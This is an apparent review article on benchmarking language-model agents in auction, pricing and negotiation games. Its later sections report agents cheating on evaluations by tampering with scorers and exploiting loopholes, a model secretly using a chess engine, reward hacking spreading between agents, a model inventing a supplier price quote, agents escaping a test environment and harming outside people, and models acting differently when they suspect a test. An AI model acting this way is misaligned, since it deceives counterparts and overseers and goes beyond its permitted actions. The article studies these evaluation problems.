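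On each turn, a player either auctions the top card of the deck or challenges an opponent who owns the same kind of animal. The auctioneer can sell the card to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid. Bidding high therefore gives the auctioneer more money if the card is sold, but bidding low lets the auctioneer keep it cheaply.

The challenger offers some money cards face down. Each player starts with two cards worth zero, so three cards might be worth 150 coins or nothing. The opponent can take the cards unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer. If the opponent counters, the players swap offers, and whoever offered more wins the animal.

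The three programs follow fixed rules. TrackerAgent records every observed card and payment, estimates how much money the others have, and bids just above what they can afford. SetRaceAgent bids high for animals that bring it closer to a quartet and ignores animals whose quartets it can no longer complete. EconomyAgent limits its spending and targets opponents who are short of money.

Müller and Müller gave the models the rules in plain text and told them to maximise their expected score, without advice on strategy. The models could keep short notes from turn to turn. All seven were low-cost and ran at low reasoning effort.

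The two researchers ran 242 games. In 70 of them, four models played each other. In the other 172, one model faced three programs in various combinations. The overall ranking uses 98 games: the 70 between models, and 28 in which a model played one copy of each program. Ratings are calculated with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo that also works for games with more than two players and estimates the uncertainty in each rating.

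| Player | Rating | Games won against three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 ± 3.3 | 67.9% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 28.7 ± 3.6 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 ± 2.9 | 50.0% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 27.3 ± 3.3 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 ± 4.9 | 25.0% (4 games only) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 ± 2.7 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 ± 2.7 | 14.3% |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 22.1 ± 3.5 | |
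| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 ± 2.8 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 ± 2.9 | 0.0% |

TrackerAgent, which follows a few fixed rules, ranks above six of the seven models, and SetRaceAgent, also rule-based, ranks above five. The ranges of the top five players overlap, so their order is uncertain, but most of the models were clearly worse than the two rule-based agents. The win rates in the last column are a more direct comparison. Four equally good players would each win a quarter of their games. The two best models won far more than that over 28 games each, while the four weakest won only 9 of 112 games between them.

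The researchers did not test the strongest models, so the result doesn't show that such programs would beat them. The conditions also favoured the programs, which read exact numbers from the game while the models had to extract them from text. More importantly, Müller and Müller knew the game and wrote a sensible strategy into each program, whereas the models had to work one out during play. This comparison may well be useful to someone deciding whether to let a cheap model bid for them, but it does not measure how well the models could learn to play.

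As in the older tournaments, results depended on the opponents. Models did worst against line-ups with two TrackerAgents, where only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of its games. Nearly all of them did better against line-ups with two EconomyAgents.

Luck also mattered a lot. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,232 points a game with a standard deviation of 4,026, so its average over about 48 games has a standard error of roughly 580 points. Müller and Müller think the order of the deck matters more than where a player sits, but they have not tested this separately. They could test it by playing each deck four times and moving every player one seat along each time, as poker organisers did with two players.

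### Finding out why a model loses

The Cattle Trade software records every bid and offer, so specific mistakes are visible. Some models bid money they didn't have, and the rules then forced them to reveal all their cards and restart the auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did this most often, in 1.2 per cent of auctions, and the programs never did. In one game the same model challenged an opponent when it had no money, so the opponent could win with a single 10-coin card.

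Other explanations, such as self-bidding, are weaker. Müller and Müller list self-bidding, in which a model raises its own bid when nobody has outbid it, among the typical failures of language models. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins. But in their figures, self-bids made up 59 per cent of TrackerAgent's bids and 67 per cent of SetRaceAgent's. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished near the bottom even though only 9 per cent of its bids were self-bids. The auction continues until everyone passes in the same round, which may encourage self-bidding. The researchers acknowledge that the rate of self-bidding alone doesn't show a mistake.

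They also find that the best players spent most efficiently. Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.77 points per coin in a typical game, TrackerAgent 1.55 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.23. But this measure is the final score divided by the money spent, so players with high scores tend to look efficient whatever made them succeed. Overbidding is more useful for diagnosis because evaluators can measure it without knowing who won.

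### The same rivals for every model

A model's place in the Cattle Trade ranking could change if the researchers added another model. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* by giving every model the same three rivals. In their benchmark, Bazaar, four merchants compete for 24 customers over about 80 rounds. Each merchant offers every customer a product and a price. Products have three attributes with five levels each, so there are 125 possible versions. Each customer picks the offer that is worth the most to it after subtracting the price, but never tells the merchants what it values.

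Each rival is a program that sells one fixed product, with one attribute at the top level and the others at the bottom. It makes this product for $74.80, while the same product costs the model $79. The model therefore struggles to win customers who care about only one attribute, but unlike its rivals, it can combine attributes. The rivals change only their prices, raising them for a customer after a sale and lowering them after losing one. Partway through the game, half of the customers change what they want without announcing it.

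Ahmed and colleagues tested 21 versions of 11 models, running several models at more than one level of reasoning effort. Most versions played ten games. The table shows some of the results.

| Merchant | Profit | Auctions won | Profit per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 |
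| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 |

Thompson sampling is a statistical method from 1933 that tries each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best. Here it learned only from whether its offers won, while the models also saw the winning product and price. It still out-earned 9 of the 21 model versions. GPT-5.4 earned seven times as much at high reasoning effort as with no reasoning, which is another reason to be cautious about Cattle Trade's low-effort results.

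Since the researchers know what customers value, they can calculate the best profit available in each auction. Suppose that a customer values a product at $100, that the model can make it for $80, and that the best rival offer would leave the customer $12 better off. The model can charge just under $88 and earn almost $8. If it charges $83, it earns $3 and gives up almost $5 of possible profit. If it charges $90, it loses the sale. Over a whole game, even the best model earned less than a third of the possible profit. High-effort models lost fewer sales but gave up more profit by charging too little.

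The researchers emphasise that Gemini 3.1 Pro won the most auctions but Opus 4.6 made the most profit, though their statistical tests found no significant difference in profit between the two. They also conclude that models that learned quickly at first adapted badly after customers changed. Part of this pattern may come from how they measure adaptation, because they compare each model against its best win rate before the change, and a model with a high peak can drop further.

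Bazaar controls for luck better than the Arena or Cattle Trade. Each game has a random seed that fixes the rivals' random choices and the timing of the changes, and different models play the same seeds. Sodomka's group used a similar method for TAC's supply-chain game. The drawback is that models face a narrow range of rivals. A model that profits from combining attributes might do much worse against a rival that copied its products.

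### Scoring deals by what happens next

ANAC's 2019 Diplomacy league ended up rewarding the agent with the most accepted proposals, whether or not those proposals helped anyone. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) presents a negotiation game that scores the consequences of deals instead. Six simulated countries bargain over tariffs and shares of trade once a year for five years. The software turns signed deals into exact terms, rejects impossible ones and simulates the resulting trade. A country's score combines economic growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and the supply of critical goods.

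A deal can disappoint even if both sides keep it. Suppose a country needs 100 units of cobalt and agrees to buy 30 per cent from one exporter. Other countries have ordered 50 units from that exporter, which can produce only 40. If all orders have equal priority, the country receives

40 × 30 ÷ (30 + 50) = 15 units,

half of what it was counting on.

A language model with ordinary prompting reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, but its final score was only 57.1. The researchers' own agent, TACTIC, which keeps notes on how earlier deals turned out, scored 68.8. Over 20 consecutive games it improved from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that carried no lessons from game to game reached 65.2. These 20-game results come from only three random seeds.

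Kong and colleagues designed both TradeWar and TACTIC, the agent that did best in it, and they built TACTIC to address the failures that TradeWar is meant to expose. Estelle's group considered it an advantage of TAC that someone else had designed the game. TACTIC's results would be more convincing if they came from a negotiation game designed by other researchers, or from TradeWar games against agents that other teams had built for it.

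### Which safeguards are common?

The table compares the five evaluations on practices that mattered in the older competitions. A dash means that information is missing, not that the practice is absent.

| | Concordia | Vending-Bench Arena | Cattle Trade | Bazaar | TradeWar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the competitors | Open entry | Organisers | Organisers | Organisers | Organisers, who include their own agent |
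| Simple baseline | "Rational agent" | — | Three programs | Two statistical learning methods | Model with ordinary prompting |
| Held-out opponents | Yes | — | No | No | — |
| Control for luck | Statistical adjustment for scenarios | Repeated games | Balanced line-ups, but new decks | Same random seeds for all models | Same seeds and shocks |
| Public records | Code of the agents | Excerpts from emails and reasoning | Full logs kept, release unclear | — | Code of the benchmark |
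| Rule on exploits | Bans outside help and overlapping entries | Reports misconduct but doesn't penalise it | Software corrects or penalises invalid moves | — | Software rejects invalid terms |

Simple baselines and repeated games are common. Most of the researchers also report some measure of uncertainty. Open entry and held-out partners are rare, and only Concordia clearly has both.

Organisers who pick the competitors can arrange a balanced schedule, as Müller and Müller did when they had every pair of their six main models meet at least twice. Nobody can enter weak copies to help a friend. The organisers also didn't build most of the models they tested, which keeps some of the independence that TAC valued. But organisers lose the entrants who spent months looking for weaknesses in the rules. TAC's organisers learned about day-0 buying because 20 teams wanted to win. A model playing a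 game for the first time may never find such a flaw, and the evaluation will then look sounder than it is until somebody trains a model to do well in it.

Written rules about acceptable play are also rare. Cattle Trade's software can handle a bid that breaks the rules, but a check like that wouldn't catch Opus 5.5's invented price, because the game it was playing doesn't forbid lying to a supplier. TAC's organisers would probably have let the result stand and changed the game for the next year, for example by having suppliers ask for proof of a rival's quote.

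## What is different when the competitors are language models?

An entry to TAC or ANAC was a finished program. Its team had chosen everything that affected its play, and organisers could run the same file again a year later. Language-model agents are harder to specify fully and to rerun unchanged, and some of the older methods work less well for them.

### What counts as the entrant?

A language-model agent combines a model with a prompt, any tools and memory, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Evaluators themselves often choose everything except the model, then publish the results as a ranking of models.

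*MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the prompt can matter. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, played five text games against three other models. The table gives its win rates in three of the games and its average over all five.

| Prompt | Simple negotiation | Kuhn poker | Briscola (a card game) | Average of five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.3% | 39.1% | 0.3% | 25.1% |
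| "Reason step by step" | 27.8% | 46.5% | 30.4% | 31.1% |
| "Compare several lines of reasoning" | 26.3% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Tuned by MEMO | 54.9% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 49.5% |

MEMO is a procedure that lets the model play 2,000 practice games against itself for each type of game, keeps the prompts that win and saves lessons from finished games. The model's average win rate almost doubled without any change to the model itself. Asking it to reason step by step helped at cards but hurt in the negotiation, so evaluators can't remove the prompt's influence by giving every model the same sensible prompt. Xie and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could reverse how models ranked.

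Some of these differences probably have little to do with strategy. GPT-4o-mini had a win rate of 0.3 per cent at Briscola under the standard prompt, so it could probably barely play the game. *Augur* (2026), which tests decisions about product releases, reports a similar case, in which one fine-tuned model got none of 11 cases right with a generic prompt and eight (73 per cent) with the prompt used in the actual product. With the generic prompt, the models tested often gave answers outside the five permitted ones.

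The language of the prompt also affects how models play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used games with identical rules and payoffs, and found that models most often refused to cooperate at all when prompted in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. When prompted in English or Chinese, they tended to repeat moves that had worked and change those that hadn't. The paper concludes that language has a stronger effect than the choice of model. It bases this on the languages ranking in much the same order for every model, which shows only that the effect is consistent.

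A small change in temperature can alter a result. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.2. Its measures of what models believed barely changed, but its measure of how often the model OLMo ignored the state of the game in Kuhn poker fell from 1.00 at temperature 0 to 0.00 at 0.2. At temperature 0 a model always gives its most likely answer, so a slight preference for one move may lead it to play that move every time.

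The choice of model still matters. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best. One model did this in all 30 trials and another in only one. But the second model usually bid close to its true value, and the item went to the right bidder every time, so the mistake had little effect.

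Evaluators can treat the prompt as another source of luck, like the clients in the travel game. Suppose they test a model with *k* prompts and play *n* games with each. If *a* is the standard deviation of its true win rate across prompts and *b* that of a single game's result, then

standard error = √(*a*² ÷ *k* + *b*² ÷ (*k* × *n*)).

If *a* is 10 percentage points and *b* is 50, a thousand games with one prompt give a standard error of √(100 + 2.5), or about 10 points. Splitting the same thousand games evenly across ten prompts reduces it to √(10 + 2.5), or about 3.5 points.

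All this strengthens Stone's warning against crediting a victory to one part of the winning agent. An evaluator who wants to rank models should test each one under several prompts and publish the spread of results. Alternatively, the evaluator can let teams write their own prompts and rank the complete agents, which is what the older contests ranked.

### How varied is a field of language models?

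Twenty teams entered TAC's supply-chain tournament in 2003. If a similar tournament had twenty language-model agents, they might all run on three or four models, and agents that share a model may play alike even when doing so hurts their results.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and a group of people to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Models were paired with copies of themselves, and people with other people. Some pairs had to give the same answer, and others had to give different ones. When they had to match, two copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time and two people 31 per cent. When they had to differ, copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for people. Two players picking letters at random would agree about 3.8 per cent of the time.

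The travel game rewarded agents for avoiding the rooms that others wanted. If each of eight agents had to name one thing and avoid the others' choices, the 27 per cent rate would produce an average of 7.6 clashing pairs out of 28, and the human rate about one. Bidding for hotels is very different from naming a city, but the seven EarlyBidders in Stone and colleagues' experiment show how much such clashes can hurt agents.

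The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure. Presumably the copies then tended to choose the same obscure answer. Raising the temperature reduced agreement, as did telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random, but the models were worse than people at giving different answers at every temperature. Telling a model that it was facing an exact copy of itself had little effect. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did, so mixing models helps somewhat.

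When all the competitors are the same model, its habits can determine how well the market works. This happened in the double auctions run by Struski and colleagues, where the competitive outcome was six trades a round.

| Model used for all 22 traders | Trades in the fifth round | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 67% |

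The GPT-5.4 traders rarely closed the last gap between the two sides' offers, so many never traded. One such trader might do well among more eager partners, as the waiting program that won in 1990 did, but these markets can't show whether it would.

The older competitions also had less variety than their entry lists suggest, since two institutions supplied most of SCML's agents in 2025. But similarity between language models makes the number of entrants an even poorer guide to variety, and the lesson about duplicates more important. Nash averaging protects only against exact copies, so it doesn't cover two agents that use the same model with different prompts. Evaluators should at least say which model each agent uses. They could also average an agent's results against all opponents that use the same model before combining them with its other results.

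### Have the models already read the rules?

ANAC's rules, reports and agents are public, so a language model may have read them during training. It is hard to tell how much this helps. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, recalled how Vending-Bench sets demand but still did badly.

ANAC's human entrants read the same material, as the organisers intended, and the organisers knew what was available to everyone. But an evaluator usually doesn't know which documents a language model has seen, and one competitor may have seen more than another.

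Memorised material should be less useful in a strategic game than in a test with fixed answers. A model that remembered livingagents' strategy would still have to guess whether its rivals would keep hotel prices down. Knowing the opponents helps much more, because a model that had read the code of Bazaar's three fixed merchants could predict their prices. Contamination therefore strengthens the case for held-out tests, and in games it is probably more important to hold out the opponents than the rules.

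It also weakens the case for publishing everything. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public safety-test record launched in December 2026, the company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But outsiders can't check private items for mistakes the way TAC's entrants checked the pricing rule. A reasonable compromise is to publish opponents only after replacing them with new ones.

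An agent with internet access can also look things up during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have. ANAC avoided this in 2011 by forbidding agents to use the internet, which is simple when an agent needs only its opponent's offers.

### Can an old model serve as a yardstick?

In 2001 TAC's organisers could measure progress by changing one line of ATTac-2000, an agent from the previous year, and entering it again. A language model that runs on a company's servers is less suitable as a baseline, because the company can change or withdraw it.

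Even a model's name may come to refer to a different model. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how language models grade text, reran one of its models through a second piece of software. It couldn't rerun two others, Sonnet and Opus, because the software used those names for later generations than the study had tested. An evaluator who missed this would have mistaken a change of model for a change in the same model's behaviour.

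Dated version names reduce this risk. Struski and colleagues give them for their two OpenAI models but could identify their Google model only as a preview. A dated name doesn't keep a model available, though. Xie and colleagues measured win rates against three models, two of which are available only as a service from their makers. Researchers can't repeat the comparison once those two are gone.

This weakens the old method only for hosted models. An evaluator can store a model with downloadable weights, along with its prompt, settings and the software that runs it. Simple programs are even easier to preserve. Cattle Trade's TrackerAgent, for example, could play the same way in ten years. New entrants may learn to exploit a single fixed program, as they apparently did with ANAC's default agent in 2026, so keeping several would be safer.

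### Does it matter if a model recognises a test?

A language model may suspect that it is being tested, but this matters little for measuring skill at a game. TAC's agents existed only to play in the tournament, and a model can know that a card game is a test and still try to win.

Whether a model recognises a test matters much more when evaluators use a game to predict what the model would do elsewhere, such as whether it would fix prices with real competitors. A model that recognises the test might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Fable 5.2's suspicions in Vending-Bench seem to have made it too cautious to earn much.

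In half the runs, evaluators could tell the model that the market is a simulation, then check whether it behaves differently in those runs. If it does, its score is weak evidence of how it would behave in real markets. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have suspected a simulation in every run. Its written reasoning might reveal such a suspicion, but evaluators may not be able to count on that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anyone testing a model's honesty has less freedom to sacrifice realism than TAC's designers, who could give up some of it to make a game interesting.

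### When agents cheat outside the game

TAC's agents could only send messages that the server was programmed to handle. A language-model agent may be able to run code, read files and search the web, so it can look for ways to score without playing the game well.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

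Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. The rates are averages over the scenarios, and small differences between them mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. One variant per scenario would give each model only 125 runs, and 0.8 per cent of those is a single run. The actual number of runs must be somewhat higher, because 4.1 per cent of 125 isn't a whole number, but the lowest rates probably still rest on very few incidents. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

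Other tasks produce quite different rates. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, such as by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the test's own files. Kouremetis contrasts his finding that 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating with an earlier NIST audit, which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of another set of logs. His figure is a share of passes, while NIST's is a share of all the logs it audited. Cheated passes made up 15.4 per cent of all his runs, about fifty times NIST's figure. NIST advises evaluators to search actively for cheating.

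Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Four models cheated more under stricter prompts, but each model tried each task only once per prompt, so chance could explain some of those increases.

### Was there a rule to break?

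TAC organisers could usually say whether a trick broke a rule, but instructions in ordinary language are often vaguer than TAC's rules. Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to beat a strong chess program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine it found on the computer in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

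Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own reasoning", without forbidding the engine. The model used the engine in only one of ten games and lost nine. Hoang argues that evaluators should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from breaking a stated one, and this evidence fits the first explanation better for GPT-6 Astra. But he found this wording by trying 41 versions, and a commenter, Brendan Long, objected that people who rely on an AI system need to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

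When brokers in Power TAC abused sign-up fees, the organisers rewrote the rules. Rewriting still seems right when a prompt is ambiguous, provided the evaluator also reports the result from the original prompt. How a model interprets an ambiguous instruction is useful information for anyone who plans to give it real work.

### How cheating spreads

Exploits took weeks to spread in the older contests because people had to notice them and rewrite their agents. Language-model agents can copy each other within a single run. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents worked on tasks with automatic checks and could see what their teammates had submitted.

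When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. Rejecting the cheat wasn't enough to stop it from spreading, since 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. On new problems, with no earlier work to look at, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

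Vaid's agents were teammates, and rivals might share less or trust each other less. Still, the cheating rate measured on agents working alone may be lower than the rate in a game where they can watch each other. ANAC's rule that agents start every negotiation with no memory is therefore more useful for language models than for the programs it was written for.

Evaluators also have new ways to catch cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions from a transcript. However, the method counts only the planted loopholes, and TAC's organisers didn't know that their pricing rule was a loophole.

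What agents do during a test can now affect people outside it. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute has since tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. Evaluators whose agents have internet access can't wait until the end of a season to fix a loophole, as TAC's organisers could.

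### Are games still easier to check?

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Teams spent months fitting their agents to TAC's rules, and RoboCup's best teams became so specialised that even helpful changes confused them. A general-purpose model that gets the rules of a new game just before playing is less fitted to the test than any TAC finalist, even if it has read about similar games.

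Games with clear payoffs also remain much easier to audit than open-ended tasks. Anyone with the log of a travel game can recalculate the scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment while trying to score well on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine. It delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

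Struski and colleagues prefer simple markets because economic theory gives the best possible outcome and people have played the same game, so researchers can measure exactly how far a model falls short. They argue that results from more elaborate benchmarks can depend on particular design choices and may not apply elsewhere.

Good records also help researchers find their own mistakes. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) wrongly reported that two models stopped bluffing completely when the rules of a game were reworded. The logs for the reworded games lacked the history of play, and the analysis software had counted the missing data as zeros. The researchers corrected the figures using the raw results of each game. The wording of the prompt still had the largest effect of anything they tested, although they ran only ten games for each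 combination of model and wording. Albayaydh and Zhao likewise found that their software had misread some negotiations, and one model's success rate rose to about 97 per cent after they checked the records.

A clear payoff doesn't show how an agent earned it. Claude Opus 5.5 invented a price quote in Vending-Bench, which improved its balance just as honest bargaining would have. An evaluator who only wants to know how well a model bids can let it only submit bids, which removes most opportunities to cheat. But testing whether a model would run a business honestly requires giving it the freedom to be dishonest and having someone read its emails.
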